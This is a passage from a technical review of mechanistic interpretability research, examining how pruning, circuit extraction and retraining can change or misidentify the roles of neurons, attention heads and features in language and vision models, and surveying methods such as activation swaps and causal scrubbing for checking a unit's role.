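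Removing components from the full model can mislead in the other direction. Removing the name movers alone does so little damage that they look almost dispensable, but Gong and colleagues found that removing them together with the backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers to reverse and sort sequences and found a group of early components whose joint removal did 14 times the damage predicted from removing them individually.

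This also weakens Drori's comparison of his circuits with the units that mattered most when removed alone, because a unit with a good backup would rank low by that measure even if the full model relied on it. But Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones often stay near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. They also informally observed that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

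### Whether only the use has changed

One could object that the backup heads were already able to copy names, so the removal changed how the model used them but not their role. There is good evidence that they already had this ability. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads sometimes copy names on general text with nothing removed. The backup heads also began copying names on the Mary-and-John task when they were fed the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

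But ability is a poor definition of a role. The weights stay fixed in all these experiments, so what a head could do with a given input never changes. If a head's role were its ability, removing other components could never change it, and a circuit diagram would list what the parts can do without explaining how the model reaches an answer. Explaining why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" requires knowing which heads supply the name on that prompt, and the removal changes which heads do. The removal can also change what a head does, not just how strongly it does it. Two of the eight heads had copied both names equally and another had mostly copied "John", but all eight favoured "Mary" after the removal.

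The objection does show that some backup heads can copy names in the full model, even before anything is removed. No one has shown that Drori's question detector can likewise detect questions in the full model. It might do so on other kinds of text, or it might do so only in the pruned model. His comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because it covers only the task's sentences.

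## One unit on the task's prompts and on all text

Researchers can also misname a unit that pruning hasn't changed if they observe it on too few kinds of text. For example, a unit that responds to both questions and dates looks like a question detector if they show it only sentences without dates.

One can distinguish this from an effect of pruning by recording the unit in both the full model and the pruned circuit, on both the task's prompts and general text. The table shows which studies have made these recordings.

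| | Task's prompts | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Drori | Gao and colleagues; Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim |
| Pruned model | Drori | Apparently no one yet |

Results in the same column come from different networks run on the same text, so any difference between them must be due to pruning. Results in the same row come from one network, so any difference is due to the text. If a researcher names a unit based on its behavior in the pruned model on the task's prompts, then applies that name to the full model on all text, both the network and the text have changed. If the name doesn't fit, this comparison alone can't show whether pruning, the text, or both are responsible.

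Drori used the same prompts in both models, so narrow prompts alone can't explain the role changes he recorded. But they do limit what one can conclude when a unit's role looks the same in both. A unit that behaves identically in the two models on "when leo ran to the beach," could still behave differently between them on a recipe.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers knew that narrow text can mislead them long before they had circuits from weight-sparse models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the full model. For each neuron they picked, they read the ten sentences in a collection that gave the neuron its highest values.

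On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. On novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. This neuron was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron among those they annotated.

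The study's control suggests that neuron 221 does not have three meanings. In the control, the researchers ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for 25 neurons, 82% of those for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 lists of randomly chosen sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the rates for neurons and random directions are each uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points, so they could differ somewhat, but both are far above the 14% for randomly chosen sentences.

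Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often close together, so they look alike whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

A stricter test uses every sentence instead of the top ten. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection by a neuron's value, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. The probability of this happening by chance is $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9%, so some neurons' values do vary with a word's frequency in all four collections.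 But most of the relationships found in one collection don't hold across the others.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats the earlier advice to use several datasets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top examples show only what a unit's value correlates with, not what causes it.

This is a good reason to distrust names based on a few top examples, in a pruned model or a full one. The problem affects Drori's comparison less, because he looked at positive, negative and near-zero values.

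### One job that looked like several

Narrow prompts can also hide that a component does the same thing on all text. In the Mary-and-John task, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the negative name mover, appears to work against the right answer. McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's training data, and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words.

In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will repeat. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same to "Mary" in the Mary-and-John task, but there the repeated word happens to be the right answer. So "opposes the correct answer" describes what the head does on that task, but not what it does in general.

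To measure how much of the head this explains, the researchers replaced it with a stripped-down version. It reads only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and all it can do with each is lower that token's own logit. Averages replace everything else. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where each $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the intact model's predictions and the predictions after the change. The denominator comes from replacing the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average. The result was 76.9%. In other words, if removing the head's direct effect moves the predictions by 1, using the stripped-down version moves them by about 0.23. On the 1% of text where the head matters most, the share explained was 88.1%.

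This is unusually good evidence for a name because it covers both what the head responds to and what it does, on general text in the full model. It also helps explain why this head gives correct answers in the circuit of three connections. Without input to its queries and keys, the head can't select the word the model is about to repeat, but it can still make whatever word it attends to less likely. Pruning would then have changed the head's input role and kept much of its output role.

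*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks related heads through the training of a 160-million-parameter model, using a task with a repeated name. A set of name-copying heads was already hurting the answer at step 1,800, and a set of suppressing heads began to help reliably at step 6,000. Suppression helps on this task but hurts on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, so whether a head is "helpful" or "harmful" depends as much on the prompts as on the head. The study doesn't measure how much of these heads' behaviour on general text can be explained by suppression.

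Most heads are probably less specialized than this one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different tasks, based on the ten features most closely tied to each head. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mostly continues sequences but also helps complete acronyms on natural text.

The number of roles a unit has depends on how different two roles must be to count as separate. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) sorts roles into four broad categories, including translation and factual knowledge. Among the heads it could classify, 38% in GPT-2 XL had roles in more than one category, compared with 11% in the much larger Llama-3.1 70B.

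### Sparse circuits on general text

Weight-sparse training should make units with several roles rarer. Gao and colleagues checked whether the units in their string-closing circuit kept the same meaning across all of the training text, and found that "some but not all" did. Their example, which they say they cherry-picked, is the channel that carries the attention head's output. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. They don't report how many of the 12 units kept their meaning, so it could be most of them or only a few.

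The circuit's four main components have 41 connections, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use. The components could respond to other things or affect other things through those 32. Gao and colleagues consider 41 few enough that someone might understand the circuit without any task prompts. They are less hopeful about the circuit that tracks whether a Python variable holds a set or a string, whose seven channels have 100 connections.

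Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim described single weights in the same network, including some of the unused connections. The neuron for double quotes has four nonzero input weights. A language model wrote rules for them, which concern double-quoted text, strings after an equals sign, dictionary entries, and docstrings (the quoted notes that document Python code). One rule failed completely, and one of the weights has too small an effect to measure reliably. But if the rules are roughly right, the neuron's inputs all concern double quotes in different settings, so removing some of them would make it respond in fewer places without making its name wrong.

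Their criterion for a good rule has two parts. They set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule holds, and compute how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here, $L$ is the model's loss on the text. They then restore the weight only where the rule does *not* hold, which should repair very little. Suppose the loss is 2.000 in the intact model, 2.010 without the weight, 2.001 with the weight restored where the rule holds, and 2.009 with it restored everywhere else. The rule recovers 90% of the effect and its opposite recovers 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it holds at no more than half of the positions in the text. The last condition excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

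The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights for which a rule passed on new text. For the last column, a rule's average score over ten separate samples had to pass and be reliably better than an uninformative rule's score.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
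| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the one-sample figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The current paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The ten-sample figures are the better guide, because a rule can score well on a single sample by luck. They are lower for every model, but they make the advantage of sparse training clearer. For Drori's two models, the ratio of sparse to dense rises from about 2 with one sample to about 6 with ten.

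Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no rule that holds reliably. The method's limits on rules are part of the reason, since most rules test only one or two nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but it doesn't change the ranking of the four models.

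Establishing what even one weight does can take a lot of text. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a single-layer transformer and found that a weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. To tell which effect was larger, it measured a random sample of weights over a billion tokens. A few hundred prompts from one template aren't enough to determine that.

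### How narrow prompts and pruning combine

A mask search tends to drop any unit that does nothing useful on the task's prompts, regardless of what it does on other text, so a narrow choice of text can change the network itself.

Suppose a unit in the full model adds two inputs, one that is 1 on questions and one that is 1 on dates. None of the task's sentences contains a date, so the search removes the second input. The unit then responds to the following:

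| | Task's sentences | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Questions | Questions and dates |
| Pruned model | Questions | Questions |

The unit behaves identically in both models on the task's sentences, so a comparison like Drori's would find no change. Running the pruned model on general text would be even more misleading, because it would seem to confirm that the unit detects only questions. The unit's response to dates appears only when the full model runs on general text. Drori's method can therefore miss role changes. The more meanings a unit has, the more of them a search for one task can remove.

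The change becomes visible if some of the task's sentences do contain dates. The unit in the full model can then be 0, 1 or 2, and a value of 1 could mean either a question without a date or a date without a question, whereas in the pruned model 1 always means a question. If the full unit had many such inputs instead of two, its value might hardly predict questions at all. Drori's question detector, unit 1455, could be an example, but he doesn't report what else it responds to.

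The search can also find different circuits on different prompts even when the model does the task the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Some circuits were extracted using common words and others using rare words. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So a component can appear in one circuit and not in another without having two roles. However, the study treats whole heads and MLP blocks as units and doesn't test whether one of them responds to different things on different words.

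One neuron in Drori's sparse model would make a good test. On general text, it activates most strongly on speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the strongest 20 of its 86 input weights and found that some raise its activation on speech verbs, while others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Keeping the inputs that lower it wouldn't help on a task with only speech verbs, so the search could remove them. The neuron might then respond to "thought" much as it does to "said", but the task's prompts wouldn't reveal this because "thought" never appears in them.

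## Networks pruned for good and then retrained

A researcher who prunes a network to study a circuit can restore the removed parts afterwards. Engineers also prune networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run, but they delete the weights permanently. This usually lowers accuracy, so they train the remaining weights for a while to recover it.

If a unit in the finished model responds to something new, either the loss of inputs or the further training could be responsible. Suppose a unit's value on some image is 2 in the original network, 5 straight after pruning and 1 after retraining. Pruning raised it by 3 and retraining lowered it by 4, but someone who compares only the first and last networks sees a fall of 1 and can't tell where it came from. Further training also changes an unpruned network, so a full comparison needs four networks:

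| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| All weights kept | The original | A control for the effect of training |
| Some weights removed | The effect of removal alone | The usual pruned model |

Nobody seems to have followed the same units through all four.

### A steady count of interpretable units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether pruning makes an image classifier easier or harder to interpret. They removed 20% of the weights from ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle many times.

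To name the units, they used network dissection, a method that runs a network on images with labelled pixels. It marks the places where a unit's value is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the pixels that show a given concept, such as a colour, a texture or an object. The unit counts as interpretable if

$$\frac{|\text{active} \cap \text{concept}|}{|\text{active} \cup \text{concept}|} > 0.05$$

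This is a low threshold. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and a concept covers 200, an overlap of 20 pixels gives 20/280, or about 0.07, which is enough to pass.

In the last group of layers, the number of interpretable units, out of 2,048, held steady until about 17% of the weights remained, as did the network's accuracy. Both declined with further pruning.

Many units lost their concept or took on a different one, even though the number of interpretable units hardly changed. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still had the same concept. This means only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Since the total stayed nearly the same, other units must have become interpretable to replace those that no longer were.

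It's hard to say how much of this turnover is due to pruning. Each round restarted training from near the beginning, so any unit could have learned something else, and Frankle and Bau did not retrain an unpruned network from the same early point for comparison. If only 60% of the units in such a network kept their concepts, pruning would explain very little of the turnover. The cut-off also adds some turnover, since a unit whose score slips from 0.051 to 0.049 loses its concept label after barely changing.

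Later work on image classifiers also scored units without tracking how each one changed through pruning. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found no significant relationship in GoogLeNet between the amount of pruning and an automatic interpretability score. Some networks with extremely low accuracy still scored high. A high score apparently means that a unit responds to something recognisable, but this may differ from what the unit responded to before pruning and may be of no use to the network.

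*Concept-Monitor* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of removing weights. After each round of pruning, the researchers rewound the remaining weights to their random starting values, so the weights contained nothing learned. Some previously uninterpretable neurons still came to detect simple concepts such as colours. Training influenced the result indirectly by determining which weights to remove, much as in the masked random networks of Zhou and colleagues. These neurons changed what they responded to because they lost inputs, but they gained a simple role where they had no clear one, rather than switching from one concept to another.

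### Neurons that took over a deleted concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted the neurons for one concept, place names, and looked for the neurons that took over their role. They first trained three language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label names in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models.

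DistilBERT recovered quickly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, fell from 0.94 to 0.03 after the deletion, and was back to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. The neurons most responsive to place names were now in different layers:

| Layer | Share of place-name neurons before | Share after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, layer 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
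| DistilBERT, layer 6 (last) | 22.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.8% | 11.2% |

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moves to earlier layers. This fits the DistilBERT results, but in GPT-2 the last layer gains the most by far, and the concept ends up spread fairly evenly across layers.

The DistilGPT2 results look like DistilBERT's, with the last layer's share falling from 25.8% to 7.8%, but they are difficult to trust. When Lo and colleagues removed random neurons from DistilGPT2 as a control, the last layer's share was 7.0% before pruning and 28.3% afterwards, almost exactly the reverse. Either unpruned copies of the model differ from each other as much as the supposed effect, or one of the two tables has its columns swapped. Removing a random half of the neurons also did more damage than removing the half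 ranked highest for place names, so the ranking may not have found the neurons most important to this model.

Lo and colleagues compared the five words that activated each new place-name neuron most strongly before pruning and after retraining. Neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT, originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", two of which were among the original five.

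More generally, the neurons that took over had usually responded to similar words before, and Lo and colleagues suggest that this "primed" them for the concept. The evidence for priming is weak. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had similar old and new words, whether or not they had taken over place names. Five top words are also a poor basis for naming a neuron's role, as the BERT neuron with three apparent meanings showed. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing definite links.

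The study doesn't separate the effects of removal and retraining either, because it doesn't report what the surviving neurons responded to right after the deletion. Half the network had just been removed, so neuron 4148's inputs had probably changed before any of its weights did. Retraining must still account for most of the model's recovery, since F1 was only 0.03 without it. The neuron's top words also kept changing between the second and eighth passes, after deletion had ended.

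### A control for retraining

Zhang included the control that these studies lack, a dense model retrained without pruning. The network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet that classifies 83.7% of test images correctly. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with Wanda, which deletes weights that are small or have weak inputs, then trained the pruned models for two more passes, either on the correct labels or to copy the dense model's outputs. After retraining on labels, accuracy was 80.4% at 70% pruning and 61.5% at 90%, compared with 81.6% for the control.

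For each of 100 image classes, Zhang selected the 50 neurons in the last MLP layer with the largest estimated effect on the class's score. The next step was to measure how well each neuron separates the class from other images. Let $A$ be the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a random image of the class than on a random other image. Its discriminability is

$$D = \max(A,\, 1 - A),$$

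which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. A neuron that is usually low on zebras, with $A = 0.2$, scores 0.8, because a low value is informative too.

The table also gives the size of the circuit for an average class, as a share of all units. Zhang compared circuits that reproduce their own model's decisions equally well.

| Model | Discriminability | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.853 | 15.0% |
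| Dense, retrained on labels | 0.773 | Not in this comparison |
| 70% removed, retrained on labels | 0.791 | 15.8% |
| 90% removed, retrained on labels | 0.774 | 15.8% |
| 70% removed, retrained to copy the dense model | 0.818 | 15.6% |
| 90% removed, retrained to copy the dense model | 0.739 | 15.9% |

Retraining the dense model without pruning lowers discriminability from 0.853 to 0.773, slightly below the pruned model's 0.791. Retraining therefore accounts for the whole loss, which one would blame on pruning without this control. A gentler retraining, which lowered the dense model's accuracy by less than one point, still reduced discriminability to 0.798.

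Pruning still affects neurons. The pruned models retrained to copy the dense one also lost discriminability, and retraining alone can't explain that loss, because a dense model trained to copy itself has no error to learn from and would hardly change. In DeiT-B, a second vision transformer, pruning lowered discriminability more than retraining on labels did. Subtracting the control also assumes that training affects a pruned network the same way as an intact one, which may be wrong.

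The main limit on using this study to tell whether neurons change roles is that Zhang chose the 50 neurons separately for each model. Suppose neuron 12 is the best zebra detector in the dense model and neuron 80 is the best in the pruned one. The two models could have identical scores even though both neurons had changed. Zhang deleted individual weights but kept every neuron, and so could have tracked neuron 12 from one model to the next, but did not.

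Retraining explains only part of the slight growth in circuit size. In a separate comparison, retraining alone increased the circuits' share of all units by 0.24 percentage points, and 70% pruning added another 0.58.

Pruned models also depend more on the units they have. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of units with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy and the control kept 74%. The models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. Perhaps pruning uses up the spare capacity that lets other components compensate for a loss. If so, cutting a circuit out of an already pruned model would disturb the remaining units more than cutting one out of a dense model.

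Zhang's most direct test of removal involved no retraining. After removing 70% of the dense model's weights, Zhang restored only the deleted weights that belonged to one class's circuit, as found in the dense model. Summed over the 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random locations reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, pruning had lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's own circuit brought it back to 92%.

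This is good evidence that a mask search can find the parts of a full model that a particular class depends on. These circuits are also much more specific to their classes than Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks were to their tasks. But like any test of necessity, this one shows which parts matter, not what they respond to.

### Tracking learned features without retraining

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, come closest to tracking individual parts of a language model through pruning. They pruned three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and did not retrain them, so any change comes from the pruning itself. They tracked the features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few of them.

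The researchers trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned one. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature from the other autoencoder were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, 67% of features survived in Gemma 3 1B and 79% in Gemma 2 2B. Rarely active features survived most often. When the researchers instead removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

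These figures are probably weaker evidence about pruning than they seem. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts share only 1% to 4% of their features by this measure. Borobia and colleagues treat this as a noise floor that their survival rates far exceed, but a pruned model can hardly be more similar to the original than the original is to itself. The comparisons between original and pruned models appear to use the same random start for both autoencoders, so many directions probably match because they began in the same place. This could also explain why rare features survive, since training makes few updates to directions that are rarely active. Repeating the comparison with different random starts would test this.

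Borobia and colleagues also tried a fixed list of directions, which avoids the problem. A ready-made autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original Gemma 3 and only 2.4% after Wanda had removed half the weights. But the pruned model was almost useless. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, had risen from 64 to about 34,000. Since the old directions still fit a model this broken, a good fit is little evidence that its features do what they did before. A better test would check whether each feature is still active on the same words, but the study doesn't report this.

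Matching directions didn't predict importance either. Removing one of the 100 best-matched features changed the model's output about as much as removing one of the 100 worst-matched, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

### Choosing what to delete

Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, pruned networks of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits. They measured how much the error rose when they switched off each neuron alone, then deleted neurons in that order, starting with the least important. Performance began to fall almost immediately, even though they had measured each neuron's individual effect exactly. Some neurons evidently mattered more after others were deleted, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so the researchers changed their method to re-rank the remaining neurons after every deletion.

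A similar problem arises when engineers use circuits to decide what to delete from a language model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using ten methods of ranking its components (*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). Each time, they zeroed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks and, without retraining, tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They also gave each ranking a patching score, which measures how well the top components preserve the model's answer when all other components take their values from an altered prompt.

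Rankings with better patching scores tended to be worse guides to which components to delete, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The circuit method IBCircuit kept 98.6% of the model's accuracy. Another method, EAP-IG, had a strong patching score but kept only 57.1%, not much more than the 51.9% kept when components were deleted at random.

One possible reason is that patching leaves the rest of the network running with fairly ordinary values, while deletion sets those values to zero. A component may behave differently when the values around it are zero. Seth and colleagues found an example in another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when they looked for the circuit that refuses harmful requests. The circuit reproduced 85% of the normal difference between harmful and harmless requests when they patched the rest of the model. When they zeroed the rest instead, the circuit favoured complying with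 harmful requests, even more strongly than the full model favours complying with harmless ones. They didn't trace this reversal to particular units.

The correlation is fragile. It comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say that its sign changes across tasks. Some of the ten rankings are simple measures of weight size rather than circuits. These rankings had good patching scores, but the models pruned with them collapsed. Their accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 38%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The correlation also depends on how the pruned models are evaluated. EAP-IG was one of the worst guides by accuracy, but it gave the pruned model with the lowest perplexity on ordinary text.

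## How to check a component's role before naming it

The cheapest check on a name such as "question detector" takes two runs of the network on the same inputs, one with everything running and one with only the circuit. The researcher then compares how far the unit separates the groups that the name mentions. For a question detector, this contrast is

$$C = \bar a_{\text{questions}} - \bar a_{\text{other sentences}},$$

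where $\bar a$ is the unit's average value on each group, computed separately for the full model and the pruned model.

Comparing only the signs of a unit's values in the full model and the pruned circuit can mislead. Unit 1651 in Drori's models seems to reverse its meaning, but in the earlier numerical example, the gap between male and female names stays the same and only the contrast between names and other words changes. The correlation between the two sets of values also depends on which inputs are used. In that example, it is 1 on names alone but 0.5 when the inputs are split equally among male names, female names and other words.

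Smaller contrasts between a unit's responses to two kinds of sentences take more text to detect. Roughly 300 sentences of each kind can reveal a contrast one-sixth the size of the unit's ordinary variation, but a contrast one-twentieth the size of that variation takes about 3,200 of each. The inputs should also include ordinary text, because a unit that behaves the same in the pruned circuit and the full model on the task's prompts can still behave differently on other text.

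### Moving values between the two models

Recording a unit's values tests only its input role. To test its output role, a researcher can run the full model with the unit set to the value it had in the pruned run on the same input. Suppose the full model normally gives "?" a lead of 4 over "." on questions, and the inserted value raises the lead to 5. This would show that the unit can promote "?" in the full model but normally contributes less than the circuit suggests. If the lead stays at 4, the value that matters in the circuit makes no difference in the full model.

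The reverse swap puts the full model's value into the pruned model. If the circuit then fails, it relied on a response that the unit has only after pruning. This seems likely for unit 1455, the question detector. Drori reports neither swap, though each would take only one more run. We would learn little about unit 1455 from the first swap because the unit is at the end of the network, but we would learn more about unit 1651 because its effect passes through another whole layer.

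Asiaee uses a related test, the interchange intervention. It takes the values of kept units from a second input, inserts them into both the original and the reduced network, and compares the two answers. If the answers agree, the same values have the same effect in both. Asiaee also proves a lower bound on how often they agree. Let $D$ be the average squared difference between the two networks' logits under such swaps, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest lead that the original's top answer ever has. Then

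$$\text{agreement} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $D = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 4$, the answers agree on at least 90% of swaps. If the original is nearly undecided on some inputs, $\gamma$ is tiny and this version of the bound is useless, so the general version counts those inputs as a separate source of error.

It also helps to replace the values outside the circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between candidate circuits in a toy network, describes four tests that mix values from a normal input and an altered one. Several circuits scored perfectly on the two tests that replace the circuit's own values. The other two tests replace all the other values, to check whether the rest of the network can restore the answer without the circuit or spoil it despite the circuit. A single set of units scored highest on both, but circuits with those same units and different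 connections still tied.

### Giving the search a stricter target

Some problems are easier to prevent during the search. Gao and colleagues and Drori both train the mask on the correct answers. The nonsense task could succeed because the researcher can declare any word correct. If the target is the full model's own output, training doesn't reward a circuit for outputting "is" after Leo, because the full model doesn't output it. This requires one extra run of the full model per batch. However, it constrains only the circuit's answers, not how the circuit computes them. On prompts whose two names have opposite genders, the rule based on the second name gives mostly the same answers as the full model, so this target wouldn't exclude it.

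Testing the circuit on new prompts would rule out a result that depends on the original ones, and repeating the search with new seeds shows whether the result was luck, as it partly was in Drori's 100 runs. Before naming a unit, it helps to compare the circuits that contain it. If the unit responds to questions in some of them and to something else in others, its role depends on what else the mask removed. Repeating the search takes a lot of compute if each run also needs its own tuning.

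A more direct approach is to preserve a unit's values. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, did this for image networks. They chose one filter, which plays the part of a unit here, and looked for a small set of weights $\bar\theta$ that changes its response $f$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\bar\theta} \sum_x \bigl|f(\theta; x) - f(\bar\theta; x)\bigr|$$

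Finding the exact set of kernels (small blocks of weights, each linking two filters) that best preserves a filter's response is infeasible, so researchers used gradients to estimate how much each kernel matters to the response and kept the highest-scoring ones. For one filter in the third layer of AlexNet, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to give responses that correlated highly with the originals over 2,000 images. Other filters degraded quickly as the researchers removed kernels.

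The method protects the target filter but not the earlier filters, which can change roles just as units in a language model's circuit can. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate these filters with images computed from the pruned circuit rather than the original network, so a name based on such an image would need checking. Their score also can't detect a reversed sign or a shifted threshold, because it is the absolute value of the correlation.

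One could instead penalise changes in every kept unit, as with the squared-difference penalty suggested in the first section. But raw differences depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a network with ReLU, doubling a unit's value and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, yet quadruples the unit's penalty. Asiaee found that this matters for a pruning method that ranks units by variance. When he rescaled units at random, the method kept sets that overlapped by 0.35, about as much as random sets would. Multiplying each variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights made the sets identical. The same correction here gives

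$$\sum_i m_i\, \lVert w_i^{\text{out}} \rVert^2 \left(\tilde a_i - a_i^{\text{full}}\right)^2 .$$

This penalty is untested. It would also apply to harmless shifts, so a researcher who cares about only one distinction might instead penalise only changes in that distinction.

Asiaee's framework can also replace a removed unit with a weighted sum of kept units plus a constant. In the earlier example, removing the input $-f$ while keeping $+f$ broke a cancellation and created a false question detector. Because $-f$ is $-1$ times the kept input, a fitted replacement restores the cancellation and removes the false detector. However, the replacement adds connections that the original network doesn't have, and it can restore only what the kept units predict.

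### The two conditions of causal scrubbing

These checks examine one unit or one objective at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher first draws a diagram of what each part supposedly computes. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the diagram is right:

- If two values of a unit supposedly mean the same thing, either can replace the other.
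- If a unit supposedly doesn't matter, its value on any other input from the data can replace its current one.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and the explanation says that unit A checks whether the first exceeds 3, unit B does the same for the second, and unit C is irrelevant. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number exceeds 3 both times, so A's value on one can replace its value on the other. B's value can't, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's value can come from anywhere. The method applies these rules all the way back to the inputs and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

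$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are randomly matched to the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the replacements leave the loss unchanged.

For a network that decides whether brackets balance, an explanation of which heads matter and how two of them work scored 88%. Adding a detailed account of a third head lowered the score to 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, the usual explanation scored 35%, and a refined version scored 86%.

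To pass the test with the label "question detector", the circuit would need a low task loss and would also have to work equally well when the unit's value on one question is replaced with its value on any other, while everything outside the circuit takes values from unrelated text. Those outside values vary as they normally do, so whatever hides the question signal in the full model would tend to hide it in the test too.

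A wrong name can still pass a replacement test. For example, if every question in the data starts with "why", the names "question detector" and "why detector" permit the same replacements and get the same score. An explanation can also look better than it is if it leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

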